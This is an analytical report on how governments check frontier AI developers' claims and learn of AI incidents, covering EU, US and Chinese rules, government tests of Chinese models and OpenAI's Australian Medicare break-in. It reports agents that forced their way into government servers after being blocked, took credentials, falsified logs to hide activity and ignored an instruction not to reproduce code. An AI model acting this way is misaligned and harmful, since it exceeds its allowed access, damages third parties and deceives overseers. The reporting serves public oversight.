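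On November 6 the Commission sent the two companies further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that they had been reporting incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed, even under threat of a fine. The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

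Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, possibly within the month. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. Bloomberg expects any investigation to increase tension with Washington, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. A company's home state can retaliate against the EU for demanding information, even though it cannot redact what the company provides.

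### Gaps in the European law

The Act is weakest on models that a company has not released. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European think tank cep, points out that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The duty to report serious incidents applies to developers of models already on sale. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one it had never released, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

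OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, an official said in a report carried by Euronext. They may have done so because the law was unclear and the maximum fine was large. If so, the Act prompted them to disclose information that it did not strictly require, and a company more confident in its legal position might not have done the same. Bloomberg's sources suggested that treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research could get around the exemption.

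The other weakness is in checking what companies disclose. Virkkunen told journalists that developers of very capable models must use outside experts to test them. But an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, argues that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Until it does, the main risk for a company that makes a false declaration is that an employee or a rival might expose it.

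Better information has not made the Commission more trusting, either. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Virkkunen thinks companies' warnings about human extinction could be part of their marketing. She added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

### Washington's classified assessments

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gives the US government its own way to learn what American models can do. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Participation is voluntary for developers, who are asked to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before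 they share it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

Foreign governments cannot read the results, and developers may not see all of them. According to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, the process will probably operate as a classified intelligence function, and agencies will share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The definition of "advanced cyber capabilities" is also likely to come from the classified process. Another government would therefore struggle to tell whether a model had been covered, let alone how it scored.

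Secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of how a model attacks a power station would help attackers. The Council on Foreign Relations interprets the order as an attempt to give defenders early access to new cyber capabilities and to delay adversaries. But the government will examine how models could be used for attack as well as defence. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The Chinese government would not be able to distinguish a safety review from a month's head start for American intelligence.

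The secrecy also makes company disclosures less reassuring. In 2024, a foreign government reading a developer's system card could suppose that Washington knew little more about the model than it did itself. Now it has to assume that American agencies may hold a fuller assessment. CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* (2026) points to press coverage of how little the public knows about the government's approval of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If Washington allows a model to be sold after a review, a rival may reasonably conclude that American officials found it tolerable for the United States, but that it could still harm other countries.

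### China's binding rules and its guidance

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023 and apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Some companies, chiefly those whose services could influence public opinion, must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms before launch. Regulators can also inspect the algorithms, the training data and how workers labelled it, the analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. Regulators publish the names of registered services but not the companies' filings.

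In some respects this is stricter than Californian law, because a Chinese regulator can keep a service off the market. But the assessments focus on the content a service produces, including politically forbidden content, so a foreign government worried about cyberattacks learns almost nothing when a chatbot passes. The measures also exclude models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. Zhao adds that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service. The most capable Chinese models are often open-weight, so the rules may miss the releases that matter most abroad. Foreign governments can at least test those models themselves.

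China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released by the country's cybersecurity standards committee in September 2026, is much closer to Western concerns. It covers models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and it recommends that developers validate safety during training. However, the framework is only guidance, and Zhao stresses that it gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to see a model in training.

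The framework is therefore better evidence of what worries Chinese officials than of what Chinese companies do. It still has some value for reassurance, because a state body wrote it and it gives foreign diplomats a list of dangers that Beijing has acknowledged in writing. If later rules make parts of it compulsory, as happened with China's earlier industry pledge on algorithms, foreign governments can compare the binding version with the guidance and see what Beijing left out.

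### A voluntary form with standard questions

The OECD's reporting framework, the G7 questionnaire that the Future of Life Institute tracks, has the opposite strengths. It grew out of the Hiroshima Process, in which the G7 agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. Companies report under seven headings, including how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents. The OECD does not verify the answers, and the framework sets no fine for exaggeration.

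Twenty organisations had filed answers by September 2025. Many were Japanese technology companies, and only a few, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, build frontier models. A foreign ministry can compare their answers more easily than it can compare their Californian reports. But participation is voluntary, and the companies a ministry most needs to compare may not take part.

### One test result under three sets of rules

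Suppose an American developer finds that a new model can break into a power grid's control systems without human help. The developer uses the model internally for four months, then sells it in the United States and Europe.

In California, the developer's confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services should cover any catastrophic risk from its internal use. The result is not a "critical safety incident", because no harm has occurred, so the 15-day deadline does not apply. When the developer releases the model, it must publish a summary of the assessment and its results, but it may redact details to protect public safety or national security. If it also volunteered the model for testing under the executive order, federal agencies may know more than the developer, but they will not publish what they know.

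In the EU, the developer may have to tell the AI Office little while the model is still internal. By the time the model is released, a developer that has signed the code must explain the result and its safeguards in its report to the AI Office. If the report is vague, the Commission can demand the test records and fine the developer for misleading answers. The public might see only a summary.

American developers like Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in mainland China, so suppose a Chinese developer gets the same result. If it launches a public chatbot, it may have to file an assessment with regulators, but the assessment would not necessarily include a test of whether the model can attack a power grid. Framework 3.0 advises the developer to deal with such dangers. If the developer only publishes the model's weights, it may not have to file anything.

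A third government, such as Brazil's, would probably learn nothing during the four months of internal use. Once the model was released, that government could read the Californian report, in which a redaction might be the most informative part. Suppose Brazil's officials think there is a 20% chance that the model has a dangerous cyber capability, and that developers redact cyber results with probability 0.6 when the model has such a capability and 0.1 when it does not. After seeing a redaction, the officials should raise their estimate to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08), or 60%, but they still would not know which systems to repair.

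Brazil might find the Chinese chatbot's name on a list of registered services. If the model's weights were public, Brazil could run its own tests, provided it had the experts and the hardware.

Brazil might get more detail about the American result from the European Commission than from the company. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if it has an arrangement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Brazil would have to negotiate that arrangement before it needed the information, and the Commission could still share only what the developer had told it.

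## How governments test foreign developers' claims

A government that reads a foreign developer's system card can accept it, ask the company for access to the model, test whatever version the public can get, or restrict the model's use. Accepting the card takes no work, and most governments have few testers of their own. Access through the company gives the best view of a model, but the company can withhold it, as the European Commission found with Mythos. A government can test the public version without anyone's permission, though the model's safeguards may hide what it can do. Restricting the model's use protects the government but gives it no new information about the model.

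Testing is only weak evidence that a government distrusts a developer, because governments also test models from friendly countries. If a government is almost as likely to test a trusted developer's model as a distrusted one's, a test should barely change an observer's belief about whether the government trusts the developer, just as the system card barely changed the observer's belief in the earlier worked example. The observer learns more by comparing the developer's figures with the ones the government adopts after testing.

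### American tests of Chinese models

AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, so it would probably test them whether or not it believed their developers' claims.

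NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model. R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

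How far behind a model looks depends heavily on the subject tested. That December, CAISI published scores for the same models alongside its test of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot AI model. GPT-5 scored 73.5% on Cybench, a cyber benchmark, and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40%. On MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge, GPT-5 scored 89.8% and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 89%. An official who saw only the knowledge scores could reasonably have judged the two models equally capable.

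CAISI (2026) reached a more precise estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April. Its method assumes that a model with ability θ solves a benchmark task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), and CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If GPT-5.5 has a 90% chance of solving a task, V4 Pro should have about a 39% chance.

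DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed most like GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier, and CAISI put its lag at eight months. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked as good as American models only two months old. It fell further behind on other tests, including two that CAISI describes as uncontaminated, meaning that developers should not have had the questions to train on. On one of these, PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The two models were only five points apart on the public benchmark SWE-Bench Verified.

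Comparing two months with eight is slightly unfair to DeepSeek, because CAISI derived the two-month figure from DeepSeek's scores, not from the company's own estimate. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, the company acknowledged in its technical paper that V4 trailed the best models by about three to six months. That is two to five months less than the American government's estimate of eight.

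Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI also tested its cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, for which Zhipu had reported no results. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop exploits, but no publicly available hijacking attack succeeded against it.

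### Weaknesses in the American tests

CAISI is hardly neutral. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates", according to NIST. Chinese readers have good reason to discount a test announced in those terms.

CAISI's later reports give a sceptical reader less to object to. CAISI committed to its benchmarks for DeepSeek's V4 Pro before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It ran the mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 with a prompt that Zhipu supplied, and the scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt. It also published findings that did not suit Lutnick's message. In 2025 an American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best model for 35% less on average, but by 2026 V4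 Pro was cheaper than its American rival on five of seven benchmarks.

The choice of comparison model can still change a result greatly. CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost only with that of GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model, and found V4 Pro at most 53% cheaper. Britain's institute compared it with the larger Opus 4.5 on cyber tasks that both models solved reliably. V4 Pro cost $0.28 a task, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much.

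Keeping a benchmark private stops developers from training their models on its questions, but it also stops them from checking whether the questions were fair. DeepSeek has to trust CAISI's PortBench score, much as the US government would have to trust DeepSeek's reported scores if it ran no tests itself.

### What Britain can see

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests Chinese models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models, whose weights are private. The institute first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

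UK AISI then had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute combined the results of both parts and reported a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. That range understates DeepSeek's lag, because V4 Pro did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and behind the best models of its time.

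The institute says its cyber results cannot be used to infer other capabilities, so a defence minister could not cite them to claim that China is four to seven months behind in biology, let alone in military AI. A lag in months also does not measure the difference in ability, because models improve faster in some months than in others. For example, ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's browser engine into working attacks. In CAISI's run of it, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, although they came out only about two months apart, with Mythos Preview first.

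Britain can make these comparisons partly because American developers give it access that it does not have to Chinese ones. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on working directly with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities in leading systems "before they are widely used". UK AISI has evaluated both the withheld Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was the second model to complete one of its full attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

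The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and compared it with American models (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). They ran the American models without system-level safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, because refusals would have partly hidden what the public versions could do.

A rival state can test only the public version of an American model, and the better the safeguards on that version work, the less the state can learn about the underlying model. American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer even the public version in mainland China. Suppose a Chinese laboratory obtained an account anyway and tested a model that could complete 76% of exploit tasks, but filters blocked 19 of every 20 requests. The laboratory would record a success rate of about 4% and could not tell whether the model was weak or well guarded.

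The institutes published their results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 on July 23, before the company had released the weights. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76%. It never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20 on average. But it completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts. Shen (2026) notes in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name the American models, so Moonshot could not have repeated the comparison.

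### What open weights disclose

When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can repeat its tests instead of trusting the account in its system card. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so Zhipu could not watch the tests or substitute a better-behaved version. A company that exaggerates what an open-weight model can do therefore runs a high risk of exposure. Few confidence-building measures between states let the other side examine the object in question so freely.

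CAISI warns that testing the online service Zhipu runs for customers, rather than the weights, might have produced different results, especially on safeguards. Testers can also miss important behaviour even when they have complete access to a model. Irregular, an AI security firm, found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory after being told not to, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. A test that checked only whether the answers were correct would have counted these as successes.

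A government can learn even less from a model's weights about how the developer trained it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable and of using export-controlled Nvidia chips. The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's scores fit the distillation accusation, because Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about hacking, so a model trained on Claude's answers would be good at most things but poor at cyberattacks. But Kimi K3 would also score this way if Moonshot had simply not trained it to hack. American agencies have also accused Zhipu of distillation, yet its next model was very good at hacking.

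That next model also shows how little a released version reveals about what its developer could build from it. According to Zhipu's card for *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from further training. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8. Five weeks later, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, which more than doubled its predecessor's scores on exploitation. A government that had treated the July results as the limit of Zhipu's abilities would have badly underestimated them, probably while the better version was already in training.

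Governments may also lose the ability to examine the best Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to them. The report also has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. Examining the weights of Zhipu's models could not show whether the force uses them, because military and civilian users can run the same weights.

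### The shortage of Chinese tests

China does not appear to have published an official evaluation of American models comparable to CAISI's reports. The nearest equivalents are Concordia AI's early risk ratings and the red-line study by the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which did not present the study as the government's judgement. Neither singled out American models as dangerous. In this small sample, Chinese testers have been less critical of American models than American testers have been of DeepSeek.

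Chinese agencies may test American models in secret, so a lack of published results would not mean that Beijing accepts American system cards. The leading American models are closed, which limits what the agencies can test. The agencies would also gain little by publishing results obtained through accounts they were not supposed to have.

Chinese reactions to American assessments are easier to find, and most treat the assessments as competitive moves. *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, introduced a translated CNAS report on the dangers of Chinese AI. CNAS had proposed that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. The introduction argued that talk of such threats ultimately serves to lobby Washington to suppress China. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions for distillation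 in July, Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026) quoted the Chinese trade researcher Zhou Mi, who attributed such claims to anxiety and a "technological hegemony mindset". These sources are commentators and a state newspaper, so they show how China responds to American findings in public, but not whether its officials believe them.

### Why governments restrict models

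Governments can ban an AI app for reasons unrelated to whether its developer has described the model's abilities honestly, so a ban doesn't necessarily show that they distrust those claims. In January 2025, for example, Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app because it was dissatisfied with the company's answers about users' data. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app the following month over similar concerns, and allowed them again in April after the company changed its practices.

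When a model's weights are open, it is easier to tell why a government restricts it. UK AISI points out that an organisation can host an open-weight model privately and send no data back to the developer. Worries about data can therefore justify blocking the developer's app, but not forbidding an agency to run the weights on its own computers. A government that forbids both must also be worried about the model, its maker or the market.

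A Department of Homeland Security order excluded DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. In November 2026, two House committees recommended extending such restrictions to other Chinese models, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and barring agencies from spending federal cybersecurity grants on them.

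The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner gave several reasons. They distrust Chinese models, which they worry may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. They also worry about dependence, and compare the models to Huawei equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. Finally, they complain that American developers struggle to match Chinese prices, and their first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative, which is at least partly a trade policy.

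Much of the committees' case also depends on believing the Chinese companies. The committees describe the models as inexpensive, customisable and competitive with leading American systems, and cite Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor coding tool as users. If the committees thought that DeepSeek and Zhipu were exaggerating, they would have less reason to fear that American firms will come to depend on the two companies. A government can restrict a company's models because it accepts the company's claims about capability but has rejected, or never considered, its assurances about safety.

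### Which claims survive a test

Governments have lowered some of the developers' claims and confirmed others.

| Model | What the developer reported | What a government institute found |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 3 to 6 months behind the best models | About 8 months behind (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | Coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Significantly below Opus 4.6 on a private coding test (CAISI) |
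| GLM-5.3 | More than double GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation | More than double its predecessor's ability to write attack code (Japan's AI Safety Institute) |

The Japanese result comes from a test published on October 30, which the news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISI had published its own assessment on September 17. It ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic post by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). NIST still put the model about four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times.

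The claims that governments found to be overstated were boasts about general ability, which help sell a model. The claim they confirmed was partly a warning, and Zhipu had delayed releasing the model's weights because of it. With only three cases, this pattern could easily be chance, and a high cyber score also helps sell a model. But the earlier reasoning about costly signals would lead us to expect this pattern, since a company has less to gain from admitting that its product is dangerous.

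CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 less than three weeks after Zhipu released the weights. American officials evidently neither dismissed Zhipu's warning nor relied on it. It is unclear how much the warning mattered, because the Action Plan gave CAISI a reason to test the model anyway.

None of these tests covered the kind of claim that matters most for reassurance. An institute can check whether a model writes exploits, but not whether its developer would withhold the next such model, or whether the developer's government would allow that. The officials who judge those questions rarely publish their estimates. The House committees put part of their findings in a classified annex, and the Chinese government has not published even an unclassified version of its findings.

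## Who tells a foreign government about an AI incident

In June 2026, an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website. No government institute could have tested the model, because OpenAI was using it only internally. Australia learned of the break-in from OpenAI nearly three months later. In cases like this, a foreign government depends on someone at the company to notice the incident, decide that it matters and choose whom to tell. The message then has to reach an official who can act on it, and that official has to decide whether the incident was an accident or an attack.

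### The Medicare break-in

OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The model was running without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament on November 23. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from a federal health institute. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian time (June 18 in the United States), it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up aggregate figures on the public health insurance scheme.

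After the site blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, and retrieved both public and non-public files. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

OpenAI found the break-in only because its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July led it to search earlier training and evaluation runs. Its security team had recorded the Medicare case by August 12. On September 1 Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in person, but the subject did not come up, according to a Guardian Australia report relayed by Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. Altman may not have known about the break-in. On September 10 OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that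 runs Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs from the public.

| What was happening | Dates in Australia | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not recorded the break-in | June 19 to August 12 | 54 |
| OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | August 12 to September 10 | 29 |
| The email sat in the inbox | September 10 to 11 | 1 |
| Services Australia checked the claim | September 11 to 15 | 4 |
| The news travelled to the prime minister's office | September 15 to 19 | 4 |
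| The government prepared to tell the public | September 19 to 24 | 5 |

The widely quoted delay of 84 days runs from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. Measured in a single time zone, the delay was 83 days.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long". Most of the criticism concerned the 29 days in which the company knew about the incident and said nothing, but the 54 days before it discovered the incident made up more of the 83-day delay. Legal deadlines for reporting usually start at discovery, so even a 72-hour rule like New York's would have shortened the delay by only 26 days.

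Better monitoring could help companies warn governments sooner. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6 that the company now monitors models in real time during training, and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this monitoring had let OpenAI warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

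Searching old records is much more expensive. OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day on its review, using about 7,000 specialised processors to go through some 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A smaller developer could hardly afford this. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian cases, a claim the Australian government has little choice but to take on trust.

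### Who judged the incident, and how

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon said at the hearing that staff had thought of the break-in as a technical matter, so they wanted to contact their technical counterparts rather than ministers.

That would have been normal practice if OpenAI had only found a flaw in someone else's website, but its own agent had used the flaw to get in. The email announced a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing, without making the intrusion prominent. The responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, acknowledged in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* that Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and often received hoaxes there. Its staff spent the first days checking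 whether the vulnerability was real, a sensible response to a tip-off from the public that was slow for an intrusion by a foreign company.

Earlier that month, OpenAI had said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. On September 16 it published its own framework and six incident reports, which did not include the Australian case. The framework puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, though the company intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. The six reports, which covered lesser-known incidents, were public about three days before the Australian prime minister's office heard about the case in Australia.

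Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned it is "better to inform even with partial information". This is probably right, but early notices will be wrong more often, and even the late notice in this case was wrong.

### How the story changed

OpenAI's email of September 10 said that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords or similar keys). OpenAI revised this account in an apology posted on September 28, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which said that the model had retrieved credentials from Services Australia, along with internal files and aggregate statistics, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). An administrator who believed the email could have left the passwords unchanged for more than two weeks.

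The Australian government also gave the public a milder account than later emerged. When Albanese announced the break-in on September 24, he mentioned three other websites that the agents might have visited. Marles said that these visits appeared to be "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and stressed that the Medicare incident was relatively minor. OpenAI later disclosed in its apology that its agents had found an exposed access key at Victoria's health department and used it to query a reporting system. They had also obtained operational logs from the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, and had tried and failed to get past access controls at the federal health institute. Marles was trying to calm the public and probably did not have these details yet.

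OpenAI says its agents did not access individual medical or crime records. Australia began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, its electronic intelligence agency, so it does not have to rely entirely on the company's account. A government task force is also examining whether anyone broke the law and whether existing procedures can handle such cases. The findings will inform AI legislation planned for 2027. The government is also considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

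Altman declined to appear at the October hearing and sent Kwon, who began with an apology. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) notes that Kwon was senior enough to show that OpenAI took the matter seriously but would attract less coverage than Altman. The company also promised money for Australia's cyber defences and a local task force with independent experts.

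Information Age's timeline shows no warning to Australia from the US government before OpenAI's email, and it is unclear whether the company had told American officials by then. Albanese complained to Altman, but technology policy experts cited in Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) thought the case could add to the tension with the United States that Australia's ban on social media for teenagers had already caused.

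### Accident or attack

Australian ministers quickly accepted that OpenAI had not intended the break-in. Albanese described an agent that would not take no for an answer. But Australia is an American ally. A Chinese ministry in the same position would have had to consider whether American intelligence was responsible and the company was covering for it.

The best evidence that the break-in was an accident was that OpenAI admitted it before anyone else had detected it. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered it without the email. A spy agency would rarely alert its target to an intrusion that nobody had noticed.

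Suppose the Chinese ministry considers an accident and espionage equally likely, and thinks a company would confess to a real accident with probability 0.8. If a spy agency were behind an intrusion that nobody had noticed, a company might falsely confess to an accident with a probability of only 0.05. A confession then lowers the ministry's estimate of the chance of espionage from 50% to 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.4), or about 6%. But if the ministry has already found the intruder, a false confession becomes a useful cover story. If the probability of a false confession rises to 0.6, the estimate falls only to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4), or about 43%. A company that spends a month checking its facts therefore risks losing most of the value of its confession, because the ministry may find the intruder in the meantime.

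OpenAI had recently waited too long to disclose another incident. Its agents had taken over a German wiki, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The article appeared on September 7, three days before the email to Services Australia. A suspicious government could conclude that OpenAI admitted the Medicare break-in because it expected another leak, although the company's review had been under way since the summer.

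An agent's behaviour can also make an accident look deliberate. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Investigators would take this as strong evidence of intent if a human intruder did it, and they might well draw the same conclusion about an agent unless someone had told them that no person was directing it.

### The American and Chinese versions of the channel

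The United States has proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, which might help with such misunderstandings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the proposal to Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20, after Trump and Xi had discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May without formalising it. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent kept export controls on chips out of the proposal and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted.

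Five days later, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's foreign ministry called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel or what each side would tell the other.

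The names may differ only because Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". But the difference could cause trouble in an incident if one government thought the channel covered any AI system and the other thought it covered only the most advanced ones.

Bessent described the American plan more fully on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that either government would be able to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. Bessent also expected the talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary listed neither subject.

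Bessent was an awkward person to propose the channel. Less than two weeks earlier, on September 8, he told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" in AI, Broadband Breakfast reported.

By November 17 neither government had published who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. On November 16 the United States had announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and China had threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the governments as having agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism, which is weaker than the White House's wording in September. The next round of the AI dialogue was due in November, but it is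 unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

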